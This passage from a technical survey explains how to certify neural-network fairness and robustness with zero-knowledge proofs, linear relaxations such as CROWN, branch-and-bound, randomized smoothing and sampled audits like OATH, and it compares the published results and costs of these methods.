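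With this check, the minimum is a valid fairness radius. Anyone whose non-sensitive features differ from the applicant's by less than the minimum gets the same decision as the applicant. This is because a hypothetical applicant with that person's sex would be in the same slice as the person and closer to them than the slice's certified radius, so both would get the same decision. The check shows that changing the applicant's sex doesn't change the decision, so the real applicant gets it too.

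### A bound on group disparity

FairProof certifies one applicant at a time, while *FAIRZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) bounds group disparity for the whole model. The direct method would be to run the model on every record of a dataset inside a zero-knowledge proof and compare the results for the two groups. Zhang and colleagues wanted to avoid that much computation and to get a result that does not depend on one dataset, since a bank could tune its model to look fair on a dataset it knows.

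The bound uses the model's weights and two sets of summary statistics, δ and Δ, which could come from a census. For each feature, δ is the difference between the two groups' averages, and Δ is the largest distance between any person's value and their own group's average.

The simplest case is logistic regression. The model computes z = w·x and uses the sigmoid function to turn z into a score between 0 and 1. The sigmoid's slope is never more than 1/4. The two groups' average values of z differ by |w·δ|, so the scores at those two averages differ by at most |w·δ|/4.

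However, the average score of a group is not the score of its average z. Write |w| for the weights without their signs. Nobody's z is more than |w|·Δ from the average of their group, so the average score is within a quarter of |w|·Δ of the score at the average. This error can occur in both groups, which gives

disparity ≤ ¼ |w·δ| + ½ |w|·Δ

Strictly, this bounds the gap between the groups' average scores, not between their rates of favourable decisions.

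The second term is a problem for any useful model. If the whole bound is at most 0.1, then |w|·Δ is at most 0.2, and every score is within 0.05 of the score at the group's average, so the scores of two members of the same group can differ by at most 0.1. A model that gives good and bad borrowers clearly different scores cannot get a bound that low, however equally it treats the groups.

For a deeper network, Zhang and colleagues repeat the argument at each layer. Let D be the length of the vector of differences between the groups' averages, S the list of the largest deviations from a group average just before the activation function, W the layer's weights and L the steepest slope of the activation function. Then

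D after the layer ≤ L · ||W|| · D before the layer + 2L · ||S||

Here ||W|| is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix W can lengthen a vector. Each further layer multiplies the deviations S by at most L times the absolute values of its weights.

The printed proof of this last rule wrongly assumes that a person whose value equals the group average before the activation function is applied will also have the average value afterwards. The rule is still correct because, if all values lie within S of their average, the average distance from any one of them to the rest of the group is at most S, and the activation function multiplies that distance by at most L.

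Zhang and colleagues trained three models of each type on each dataset. The sensitive feature is ethnicity in Compas, which contains data on reoffending, and gender in the other two datasets. Disparity cannot exceed 1, so a bound above 1 gives no information.

| Dataset and model type | Measured disparity of the three models | Bound on each |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, logistic regression | 0.192, 0.074, 0.048 | 10.32, 8.87, 1.17 |
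| German Credit, logistic regression | 0.102, 0.066, 0.021 | 11.74, 10.56, 8.80 |
| Compas, logistic regression | 0.232, 0.153, 0.019 | 8.08, 2.25, 1.18 |
| Adult, neural network | 0.138, 0.095, 0.007 | 98.37, 56.99, 54.79 |
| German Credit, neural network | 0.087, 0.049, 0.014 | 2,021.59, 1,590.23, 301.22 |
| Compas, neural network | 0.249, 0.161, 0.000 | 172.99, 65.43, 9.95 |

All 18 bounds are above 1. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and call tight bounds an open problem. They propose using the bound as a score to compare models of the same architecture. In every row, the bounds are in the same order as the disparities, but differences in the bounds do not closely match differences in disparity. Between the second and third neural networks on Adult, disparity fell by a factor of more than 13 while the bound fell by 4%.

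The matching order is also less impressive than it looks. Zhang and colleagues made some models fairer by limiting the spectral norms and masking the features on which the groups differed most. They took both methods from the terms of the bound, so the training lowered the bound directly. A model made fairer another way might not get a lower bound.

### What the speed buys

The proof is very fast. Its hardest part is the spectral norm, which takes about F³ operations to compute for a matrix with F rows and columns. The bank computes it outside the proof, then supplies a full set of eigenvalues and eigenvectors, the numbers and directions that describe how the matrix stretches space. The proof checks, in about F² operations, that these reproduce the matrix and that the directions are at right angles to each other, so the bank cannot leave out the largest eigenvalue.

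Zhang and colleagues proved the bound for a network of 47 million parameters in 343 seconds on one core of a laptop. Verification took 16 seconds, and the proof was 1,175 MB. They built this network to test speed, and it is far larger than the Adult data requires. They report times and proof sizes for it, but not the value of the bound.

On the smaller Adult network, proving the bound took 0.47 seconds, while running the network on all 45,222 records inside a proof took 40 seconds. The slower method gives the measured disparity on those records. The faster one gives a bound of 55 or more on a quantity that cannot exceed 1, so an auditor would choose to wait the extra 40 seconds. For a network of 42.5 million parameters, the slower method would take an estimated 6,227 days, and OATH, which proves only a sample of the model's decisions, would take 115 days. Only the bound is practical at that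 size, but it must be below 1 to limit disparity.

### Successors in 2026

Zhong and colleagues' system, PANDA, improves on FairProof by certifying with CROWN, an established algorithm that does not explore regions. For each ReLU, CROWN finds the range of possible inputs, then bounds the ReLU's graph over that range with one straight line above and another below. If the input lies between −1 and 3, for example, the upper line rises from 0 to 3, and the lower line can equal the input. CROWN combines these lines through the layers to bound how far a rival class's score can exceed the predicted class's score anywhere in the ball.

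The bank runs CROWN outside the proof. For each ReLU, it then has to prove only that the upper line meets the graph at both ends of the range and that the lower line is one of the two permitted ones. The work grows polynomially with the number of units. For digit networks with 2.9 million parameters, proving took three to six minutes and verification took 9 to 14 seconds.

On FairProof's Adult network, which has layers of eight and two units, PANDA took 35 seconds and FairProof took 66, including setup. PANDA's proof was 4 MB, and FairProof's was 19 KB. On a digit network with one hidden layer of 20 units, FairProof's setup took 32 minutes, and all five proof attempts failed. Four ran for more than an hour, and the fifth needed more than 512 GiB of memory. The comparison somewhat favours PANDA, because the tested version of PANDA omits the final layer of cryptography that hides the weights.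 Zhong and colleagues also have not proved that rounding to whole numbers preserves the guarantee.

PANDA certifies a radius that is fixed in advance and measured in the maximum norm. Its public claim includes the predicted class, which would prevent FairProof's error. A bank could prove the claim once for each value of a sensitive feature such as sex, using the same class each time. If the decision changed with sex, at least one of these proofs would not exist.

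The fast bounds are loose here too. CROWN certified between 93 and 100 inputs on each of the digit networks. Out of 100 tests on each of three other benchmarks, it certified 54 for a model that sorts medical queries by risk, 18 for one that controls a simulated lunar lander, and 3 for one that detects text written by robots. The remaining inputs may be fragile, or they may be robust but CROWN cannot prove it.

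Zhong and colleagues describe two other systems from 2026. Azkaban proves a different kind of bound and accounts for rounding rigorously, but its proofs are slower and larger than PANDA's. SecureCROWN hides the applicant's data from the bank and the model from the applicant, but it assumes the bank follows the protocol honestly, and outsiders cannot check the result.

Measuring group disparity has become a serious alternative to bounding it. *ZK-SR117* (2026), a design for audits by bank supervisors, proves the measured gap between two groups on real mortgage applications from 2022. It splits 32,768 records into 32 batches and proves each in under four seconds, or about two minutes in total. The result was within 0.0029 of the true value on the held-out data, and selecting the records at random makes it harder for the bank to pick favourable ones. Measurement cannot replace the bound for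 local individual fairness, which concerns every possible input near one applicant, because testing a sample of those inputs cannot rule out a different decision on an untested one.

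## The case for exact values and tighter bounds

On three of the benchmarks in the previous section, the fast certifier CROWN left 46% to 97% of inputs uncertified. People who want exact values or tighter bounds see this as the main defect of fast bounds. A robust model can fail its audit, and a reader of the report cannot tell whether the model or the proof was weak.

In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki and colleagues (2026) tested two handwritten-digit networks with the same architecture but different training, letting every pixel change by up to 0.1. A fast verifier based on linear programming certified 82% of the images for one network and 42% for the other. A slower verifier based on semidefinite programming, which can also use constraints on products of variables, certified 88% for both. An auditor with only the fast verifier would have judged one network about half as robust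 as the other. The fast verifier's results differed because the network that scored 82% had been trained with the same linear relaxation that this verifier uses.

Two models that make the same decision on every input can have different certified radii. Suppose a model decides by the sign of max(x, y). At the input (1, 1), the score is 1 and changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, so dividing the margin by the sensitivity certifies a radius of 1. The nearest input with a different decision is the origin, so the exact radius is √2. With 100 features instead of two, all equal to 1, the certified radius is still 1 but the exact radius is 10. If another model had the same boundary but used the distance to it as the score, the division would give the exact radius.

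*Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (Leino, 2023) proves that every decision boundary has such an ideal score, but that ReLU networks in general cannot compute it. The points at a fixed distance from a corner of the boundary form a curve, while the level sets of a ReLU network consist of flat pieces. A larger network can approximate the curve, but the extra units serve only to make certification easier.

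### Measured slack

Measuring slack requires an exact method, so the network must be small or unusually well suited to one. The measurements here date from 2019 to 2021. Jordan and colleagues compared the exact radius with Fast-Lip on 128 images of the digits 1 and 7. Fast-Lip, one of Weng and colleagues' bounds, divides the margin by an upper limit on the sensitivity. They computed the exact radius with both GeoCert and a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which a variable for each ReLU must be 0 or 1.

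| Hidden units | Norm | Average fast bound | Average exact radius | Ratio | Seconds: fast bound | Seconds: GeoCert | Seconds: mixed-integer program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | Euclidean | 1.289 | 1.555 | 0.83 | 0.010 | 4.789 | 4.030 |
| 70 | maximum | 0.136 | 0.191 | 0.71 | 0.010 | 1.300 | 0.947 |
| 40 | Euclidean | 1.319 | 1.607 | 0.82 | 0.013 | 21.852 | 5.831 |
| 40 | maximum | 0.132 | 0.187 | 0.71 | 0.007 | 4.031 | 0.689 |

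These ratios are respectable for a computation that takes a hundredth of a second. The Carlini-Wagner attack, a standard method, had a larger error in the other direction. GeoCert's counterexamples were on average 31.6% closer to the original images than the attack's, so the attack overstated the radius by about 46%.

Croce and colleagues checked the same attack on a traffic-sign network, using 12,596 test images for which they had the exact radius. The attack overestimated the radius by at least 10% for 2,330 of the images, and by 235% in the worst case. It also took 16,327 seconds, while their own method produced all its bounds and exact values in 1,701. An auditor who finds a lower bound too pessimistic would therefore gain little by reporting the result of an attack instead.

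The bounds were much looser on larger networks. Fromherz and colleagues compared their projection search, run for 60 seconds per image, with Fast-Lin, another bound of Weng and colleagues, which took under two seconds. On three networks with between 2,000 and 3,000 hidden units, Fast-Lin's bound for the median image was 33%, 69% and 4% of the projection bound. The projection bound may itself be below the exact radius, so Fast-Lin's bound may be an even smaller fraction of that radius. On the four images for which the search found the exact radius, Fast-Lin certified between 4% and 15% of it for three and 0.8% for the other.

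On networks trained for certification, the certified radius can be almost as large as the exact one. Where Croce and colleagues had exact values for such networks, the exact radius exceeded a bound from a convex relaxation by an average of 0.6% on traffic signs and about 7% on images of clothing. Because the certified radius ranges from below 1% to above 99% of the exact radius, an auditor can't estimate the exact radius by applying a correction factor to the certified one.

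Exact methods can be slow, so they may certify fewer images when time is short. With two minutes per image and a fixed radius of 0.25, Fromherz and colleagues' projection search took a median of 0.012 seconds on their smallest network, while GeoCert, an exact method, took 10.99 seconds. The projection search certified 87 of 100 images, left 4 unknown and ran out of time on 1. GeoCert certified 82 and ran out of time on 9. On a network with nine layers instead of three, the projection search certified 44 images and GeoCert certified 10.

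### Why relaxations are loose

The following network, constructed for this purpose, shows what CROWN and similar methods lose by enclosing each ReLU separately between straight lines:

f(x) = 1.5 − ReLU(x + 1) + 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

The score is 1.5 everywhere except between x = −1 and x = 1, where it dips to a minimum of 0.5. It is always positive, so the decision never changes and the exact radius at x = 0 is infinite.

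Now suppose a certifier tests radius 2, so x lies between −2 and 2. The tightest straight line above ReLU(x + 1) on that range rises from 0 to 3 and passes through 1.5 at x = 0, where the unit's actual value is 1. The tightest line above ReLU(x − 1) rises from 0 to 1 and passes through 0.5 at x = 0, where the actual value is 0. With both units at these heights, the lower bound on the score is 1.5 − 1.5 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, so the certifier cannot certify this radius.

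The same calculation for other radii shows that the relaxation cannot certify any radius above 1.5. Better lines would not help, because each unit already has the smallest possible convex enclosure. The bound is loose because the relaxation lets both units exceed their real values at the same x. Methods that add constraints linking several units, such as semidefinite programming, can remove some of this looseness, but they take longer to run.

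### Branch-and-bound

Splitting the problem into cases removes all the slack. In the example, the middle unit, ReLU(x), is off when x < 0 and on when x > 0, so the certifier can handle the two sides separately.

- **Off, x between −2 and 0.** The middle and last units are both zero. The line above ReLU(x + 1) now rises only from 0 to 1, so the score is at least 0.5.
- **On, x between 0 and 2.** The first two units equal x + 1 and x exactly. The line above ReLU(x − 1) is x/2, so the score is at least 1.5 − (x + 1) + 2x − x/2 = 0.5 + x/2, which is again at least 0.5.

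Both bounds are positive, so the model is robust at radius 2. The same split proves robustness at every other radius, and 0.5 is the true minimum of the score.

Branch-and-bound repeats this step as often as necessary:

1. Run an attack. If it finds a counterexample within the radius, answer "not robust".
2. Compute a cheap lower bound on the margin over the whole ball. If it is positive, answer "robust".
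3. Otherwise choose a ReLU that could be either on or off, and split the ball into those two cases.
4. Compute the bound again in each case. The chosen unit is now linear and adds no slack, and the ranges of other units often shrink too.
5. Discard the cases with a positive bound and split the rest. If no case remains, answer "robust".

The splitting must end, because once every unit is fixed the network is linear and a linear program gives the exact answer for that case. With n undecided units, there can be up to 2^n cases. In practice, the running time depends on how early the relaxation's bound can rule out a case, so a better relaxation also makes the exact method faster. For networks with few inputs, many tools split input ranges instead of units.

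α,β-CROWN, the leading tool of this kind, adds several refinements to CROWN. It adjusts the slopes of the lower lines to raise the bound, carries the condition from each split through the whole calculation, and adds inequalities that exclude impossible combinations of units. In 2025 its developers added a step that also removes the part of a case they have already proved safe. On networks that certify the stability of a control system, this cut the running time by more than half, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

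### Bounds that improve with time

An auditor can start with a quick bound and use branch-and-bound to tighten it toward the exact value. At every stage, the smallest bound among the open cases is a valid lower bound on the margin, and it never falls after a split if the program keeps the better of the old and new bounds. However, each run tests only one radius, and a run that stops early certifies nothing at that radius.

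GeoCert can start from Fast-Lip's lower bound on the radius and raise it until it is exact. Jordan and colleagues ran GeoCert for five minutes per image on a network with 60 hidden units, which was too short for it to finish, and reported results for five randomly chosen images.

| Image | Fast-Lip | GeoCert after five minutes | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.782 | 2.251 | 26% |
| 2 | 1.319 | 1.356 | 3% |
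| 3 | 1.501 | 1.620 | 8% |
| 4 | 1.975 | 2.499 | 27% |
| 5 | 1.871 | 2.402 | 28% |

The mixed-integer program certified a radius of only 1 or 2 for each of these images. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the program tested only the radii 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 and so could not have reported 2.4.

Maleki and colleagues get a similar effect by running several incomplete verifiers in order of speed. An input needs only one sound certificate, so the slow verifier has to handle only the inputs on which the fast one failed. The saving is easy to calculate. Their semidefinite verifier took an average of 329 minutes per image. On the network where the linear verifier certified 42% of the images, 58% remained, and 0.58 × 329 is about 191 minutes. On the other network only 18% remained, which brings the average down to 59 minutes. (One of their tables gives such times in seconds instead of minutes.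 This would change the totals but not the percentage saved.)

Combining verifiers can also certify more images than the best verifier does alone. In a harder test, the linear verifier certified 14% of the images and the semidefinite verifier certified 22%. The semidefinite result was low partly because the solver often failed to converge. Together they certified 36%, so no image was certified by both.

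### What complete verifiers can do in 2026

The best evidence on current tools comes from an annual competition, whose latest round took place in July 2026. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool gains 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

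α,β-CROWN won in both 2025 and 2026. In the main part of the 2026 competition it settled 3,164 of 3,373 tasks, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its two developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

Konstantin Kaulen, who co-wrote the competition report, also entered a deliberately simple program called SuperSimple. It runs an attack and then two versions of CROWN without any splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, nearly as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs. On these tasks, a bound that is quick to compute proved about a quarter of what the best tool did.

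That figure probably understates how well bounds that take little compute work on ordinary inputs. SuperSimple has results for only 17 benchmarks, compared with 24 for the winner, and it ran without a graphics processor. The designers of several image benchmarks had also removed the tasks that plain CROWN could prove, to make the competition harder.

The winner's 94% also needs careful interpretation. Nearly a third of the tasks concern two small text classifiers with a single hidden layer of 128 units. The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million parameters but accounts for only 18 tasks, so failing all of them would barely change a tool's total. Some of those 18 tasks allow only one pixel to change, which is far easier to verify than changes to every pixel.

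A tool that is complete in theory may also contain errors. The organisers recorded 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, and one for α,β-CROWN. They hope eventually to require any tool that reports that a property holds to supply a proof that another program can check.

### Training networks that are easy to verify

A developer can also reduce the slack by changing the network. Croce and colleagues add a penalty to the training objective, based on the two distances in their one-region theorem, d_B (to the nearest switch of a unit) and d_D (to the nearest change of decision under the local formula). For each training point the penalty is

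max(0, 1 − d_B/γ_B) + max(0, 1 − d_D/γ_D)

where γ_B and γ_D are target distances, and d_D counts as negative if the model misclassifies the point. The penalty falls to zero once both distances reach their targets. This is the training that made the exact radius available for more than 99% of test images of traffic signs on one network, though for almost none on convolutional networks.

Convolutional networks still became much easier to verify by other methods. Croce and colleagues trained one on handwritten digits against attacks, the usual way to make a network robust. They found only 3% of the images to be misclassified or open to attack within a radius of 0.1 in the maximum norm, but their verifiers could not certify any image. When they added the penalty, attacks and certificates both put the share of misclassified or vulnerable images at 3.6%. The network without the penalty may have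 been just as robust.

Another of their experiments distinguishes a network's robustness from how much of it can be proven. They trained a ten-layer network on images of clothing with only the decision-boundary half of the penalty. The average certified radius was 0.13, and the average distance of a successful attack was 1.15. With both halves, the certified radius rose to 0.68, while the attack distance was 1.18. Attacks can overstate the true radius, as the traffic-sign results show, but the certified radius probably rose mostly because robustness became easier to prove.

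The penalty also reduces solving time. With a limit of two minutes per image, a mixed-integer solver spent almost 2,000 minutes on 1,000 images of digits for an ordinary network, so it timed out on nearly all of them. For networks trained with the penalty, it took between 35 and 79 minutes and settled at least 99.3% of the images.

The effect on accuracy varies widely. For the traffic-sign network with more than 99% exact radii, test error fell from 12.27% to 11.15%. On clothing images, error rose by about one percentage point in the Euclidean experiments. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it rose from 24.63% to 34.61% in the maximum-norm experiments.

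Strong regularisation can produce a network that is easy to verify but of little use. Fromherz and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network whose training discouraged its ReLUs from switching near the data. Their search reached a definite result for all 100 test images, with a median time of 0.058 seconds per image. It found 86 robust, but only 27 of those were correctly classified. For the other 59, the certificate proved that small perturbations would not change the wrong prediction.

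More recent training methods still reduce accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report that networks trained with current methods classify about 57% of CIFAR-10 images correctly when trained for a radius of 8/255, and 84% or 85% when trained for 2/255. Models trained without regard to robustness exceed 95%, according to Leino. Part of this gap comes from making the networks actually robust, so the figures do not isolate the accuracy lost by making that robustness provable.

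### The reply: scale and need

Defenders of fast bounds answer that exact methods still fail on the models people want to use. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) certify networks that label every pixel of a street scene. They build each network with a known limit on its sensitivity, and then compute a certificate for a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image in less than a tenth of a second. They report that even the leading verification competitions include only segmentation networks with fewer than a million parameters.

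Their method also produces a useful bound with very little computation. It gives each pixel a certified radius and assumes that an attacker uses the allowed change on the weakest pixels first. If the three smallest radii are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and the attacker may move the image by 0.5 in the Euclidean norm, at most two pixels' predictions can change, because 0.3² + 0.4² already equals 0.5². The bound is pessimistic, since there may be no single change to the image that alters both predictions, but it limits the damage to the whole image.

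Complete verifiers can also fail to reach an answer on much smaller networks, including some trained for certification. Ladner and colleagues report a test of α,β-CROWN on six such networks, with 10,000 images each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks, and these timeouts alone took 35 days of running time.

The timeouts bring back the ambiguity that exact methods should remove. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, the tool certified 66.04% of the images for one network and timed out on 6.58%. For a wider version of the same network, it certified 60.28% and timed out on 14.33%. The wider network looks less robust, but it could be the more robust of the two if most of its timeouts were on robust images.

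Tighter bounds take even more computation when the model must stay secret. To prove the result of a branch-and-bound run without revealing the model, a bank would have to prove a separate bound for every case it discarded. Zhong and colleagues needed three to six minutes to prove one CROWN bound on their larger digit networks. At that rate, proving a run with 1,000 discarded cases would take 50 to 100 hours for a single applicant.

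Many decisions do not need the extra precision. If an audit of the five images in the GeoCert table required a radius of 1.25, all five would pass on the Fast-Lip bound, and five more minutes of computation per image would not change the result. But if the audit required a radius of 2, none would pass on that bound, while GeoCert would certify three of them with the extra five minutes per image.

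## The case for probabilities in place of worst-case guarantees

Under a worst-case definition, a single bad input in the ball makes a model "not robust" at that radius. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, argue that this is too conservative when bad inputs are rare, because an isolated failure counts as much as a failure across a large region. An auditor might learn more from a probability of failure with a stated level of confidence. This probability is also easier to estimate, because it only requires running the model on random inputs, which works for networks of any size.

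The usefulness of a probabilistic guarantee depends on where the randomness comes from. A guarantee that holds for random inputs may mean little when an adversary picks the input.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing uses random samples to certify a radius that holds against an adversary, but the radius applies to a modified version of the classifier. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) starts from a base classifier, which can be any classifier. The smoothed version adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every feature and returns the class that the base classifier gives most often under that noise. The base classifier may still be fragile at an input where the smoothed version has a certified radius.

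Let p be the probability that the base classifier returns the top class under noise. With two classes, the smoothed model keeps its decision for every change shorter than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

in the Euclidean norm. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 because a standard normal variable falls below 1.28 with probability 0.9. If σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.64.

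The noisy copies of the input form a cloud around it. An attacker who moves the input moves the whole cloud, and succeeds only if about half of it lands where the base classifier returns the other class. Since only p is known, the proof must cover the least favourable arrangement of the classes. Cohen and colleagues show that this is a flat boundary perpendicular to the attacker's step, at distance σ · Φ⁻¹(p) from the input. Half the cloud is across when its centre reaches the boundary, so any shorter step fails. This radius is exact if the base classifier is linear. For other classifiers the true radius can be larger, but nobody can prove a larger one from p alone.

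For a neural network, p has no practical exact formula, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies of the input and pick the most frequent class.
2. Run it on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how often it returns that class.
3. Compute a Clopper–Pearson lower bound on p, which is the value of p at which a count this high or higher would have a probability of only 0.001.
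4. If the bound is above one half, put it into the formula and report the radius. Otherwise, abstain.

The result is wrong with probability at most 0.001. This is the chance of drawing a misleading sample of noise, not the share of the ball that is open to attack. Unless the sample was misleading, the decision holds for every change within the radius, including the worst one. However, the noise must be truly random. A company that ran the procedure 100 times and reported only the largest radius could raise the chance of error to nearly 10%.

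The smoothed model also has to sample when it is in use, and it abstains if the two leading classes are too close. On ImageNet, a large photo dataset, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 samples and on 1% with 10,000. The certificate gives good protection against wrong answers but little against abstention, because an adversary can make abstention much more common by moving an input to a point, still inside the certified radius, where the base classifier's answers split almost evenly.

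With σ = 0.25, the smoothed model classified 67% of ImageNet images correctly, and 49% were both correct and certified at radius 0.5. With σ = 1, it classified 44% correctly, and 12% were both correct and certified at radius 3. A change of length 1 could alter one pixel by the full range of 255 levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. Certifying one image took 110 seconds.

### The slack that comes from sampling

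Suppose the base classifier returns the same class for every possible input. Its exact radius is infinite, and so is that of the smoothed version. All 100,000 samples agree, but they would also agree fairly often if p were slightly below 1. The chance that n samples all agree is pⁿ, and setting this equal to 0.001 gives

p = 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993

Since Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.8, the procedure cannot certify a radius above about 3.8σ, however robust the model is. More samples raise this limit very slowly.

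| Samples, all agreeing | Lower bound on p | Largest radius that can be certified |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999993 | 4.35σ |

Cohen and colleagues say certifying a radius of 4σ takes roughly 100,000 samples, but their formula gives about 218,000. Increasing σ also raises the limit on the radius but lowers accuracy, as the ImageNet figures show.

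Better statistical methods can remove some of the slack. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) shows that the Clopper–Pearson bound is conservative and gives an optimal replacement. It also proposes confidence sequences, which stay valid no matter when the auditor stops sampling, so the auditor doesn't have to fix the number of samples in advance.

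*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) discusses a radius based on separate bounds for the top class and the runner-up. If the top class has a probability of at least 0.45 and every other class has at most 0.20, this radius is 0.36σ. The two-class formula certifies nothing in this case because 0.45 is below one half. Using separate bounds makes the confidence calculation harder, since bounds on several classes must hold at once.

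### The failing share of a neighbourhood

Probabilistic verification leaves the model unchanged and bounds the share of the ball on which it fails. In the simplest version, the auditor tests random points from the ball. If the model failed on more than 0.1% of the ball, the chance that 4,603 random points all passed would be below 0.999^4,603, or about 1%. If they all pass, the auditor can therefore state with 99% confidence that the model fails on at most 0.1% of the ball.

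The following example shows why this can be true of a model that is easy to attack. Take a linear classifier with 100 features that approves a loan when

50 − (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀₀) > 0

The applicant has 0 for every feature, and the auditor tests changes of up to 1 in each. By the formula for linear classifiers, the exact radius in the maximum norm is 50/100 = 0.5. Raising every feature by slightly more than 0.5, about half the change the auditor allows, reverses the decision. With random changes, though, increases and decreases mostly cancel, and their sum reaches 50 in fewer than one case in 10^17. The auditor could test a billion random points and almost certainly find no failure, even though an attack that follows the weights finds one in a single step.

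The same thing happens with Gaussian noise. If a flat boundary lies 3.8σ from an image, only 0.007% of the noisy copies fall beyond it. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a typical noisy copy is about 388σ from the original, so the nearest failure is about a hundred times closer than a typical sample, even though sampling rarely finds a failure. A small share of failures can give a radius for the smoothed model, because it decides by majority, but not for the original model.

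A bound on the share of input changes that cause failure is useful if the changes are random, as with sensor noise, and the auditor samples them from the right distribution. If an adversary picks the input, the bound only limits how often blind guessing would succeed.

Marzari and colleagues use sampling in a CROWN-type relaxation. They estimate the range of inputs to each ReLU from random points instead of proving it, which gives narrower ranges and so a tighter bound. A classical result on tolerance limits guarantees, with a chosen confidence, that at most a chosen share of the ball produces inputs outside an estimated range. They point out that this result does not limit how far outside the range those inputs may fall. To bound that distance, they use extreme value theory, a way to infer the most extreme values of a quantity from the largest or smallest ones in a sample.

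Marzari and colleagues obtained radii, at a confidence of at least 99%, that were up to 3.62 times those of worst-case verifiers and up to 3.31 and 2.26 times those of two earlier probabilistic methods. Part of the gain over the worst-case verifiers comes from removing slack, but if the samples miss a rare extreme value, the reported radius could exceed the exact one. They offer their method as a complement to formal verification, for cases that formal tools cannot settle.

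The randomness can also be in the model. In *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2025) study networks whose weights follow a probability distribution. They prove bounds on the probability that a network drawn from this distribution is safe for every input in a region. The bounds therefore cover any input an adversary chooses from that region, and they need no confidence level.

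### Confidence bounds on group disparity

Sampling works better for measuring group disparity than for measuring robustness, because disparity is a difference between averages, which a single unusual person hardly affects. An auditor can compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for each group's approval rate and compare the ends of the two intervals.

Suppose the auditor samples 1,000 decisions from each group and finds 620 approvals in one and 580 in the other, a gap of 4 percentage points. The 97.5% confidence intervals for the two approval rates are 58.5% to 65.4% and 54.4% to 61.5%. Both intervals hold with at least 95% confidence, since the two chances of error add up to at most 5%. The disparity is then at most 65.4 − 54.4 = 11 points, and it could be zero because the intervals overlap. With 100,000 decisions from each group and the same approval rates, the disparity would be between 3.3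 and 4.7 points.

An auditor learns more from even the looser bound than from FAIRZK's worst-case bounds, which all exceeded 100 points. But the looser bound assumes that the decisions are a random sample of those the company really makes. The company is the adversary here, and it could supply flattering records or use a fairer model during the audit.

### OATH: sampling decisions without seeing them

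Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024), in *OATH*, describe a system that guards against both tricks while keeping the model and the customers' data secret. It works in three phases:

1. **Certification.** The company commits to a model and a dataset, and proves in zero knowledge that the model's disparity on that dataset is below a public limit.
2. **Answering customers.** The customer and the company sign the query and the answer. The customer then sends the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of both, which reveals neither.
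3. **Audit.** The company commits to its records of all queries and answers, and proves that the disparity over all of them is below the limit. The auditor then picks a random sample of ν records from each group. For each one, the company proves that the committed model produced the answer and that the record matches the customer's fingerprint.

The disparity is thus an exact count over every recorded decision, and the sample only checks that the records are honest. To change the measured disparity by ε, the company must falsify at least a share ε/2 of the records in one of the groups. The probability that the audit misses all of them is at most

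(1 − ε/2)^ν

With ν = 3,800, or 7,600 checked records in total, a company that shifts the disparity by 1 percentage point escapes detection with probability 5.34 × 10⁻⁹, and one that shifts it by a quarter of a point escapes with probability 0.0086. (One passage gives 5.34 × 10⁻⁹ for ν = 1,000, where the formula gives about 0.007.) If the audit shows a disparity of at most 5 points, a true disparity above about 5.24 points would have had less than a 1% chance of passing.

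This guarantee holds even if the company cheats deliberately, because it must commit to its records before it learns which ones the auditor will check. The number of checks depends only on ε and the desired confidence, so a company with a million customers needs no more checks than one with 100,000.

Each customer's query took about 0.23 seconds, compared with almost four minutes for a FairProof certificate. On five standard datasets, the audit of a logistic regression took about 83 minutes. For a network of 42.5 million parameters, Franzese and colleagues estimate 9.7 seconds of offline proving per query, averaged over a million queries. Most of that time goes to work that doesn't increase with the number of queries: the company must prove 7,600 decisions in the audit and 10,358 in the certification phase, at 535 seconds each.

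OATH assumes that the parties do not collude and that the company cannot invent customers. A company that invented applicants from the disadvantaged group and approved them all could reduce its disparity without falsifying any record. The result also covers only past decisions, so predicting the disparity among future customers still requires a confidence interval.

### Proven probabilities for language models

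A language model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random from probabilities that it computes. So even the response to a fixed prompt has a probability of breaking a constraint, such as a ban on revealing private data. The probability of a particular response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Anyone with access to the token probabilities can prove bounds on the probability of a violation, with no sampling error, by adding up the probabilities of the responses they have checked.

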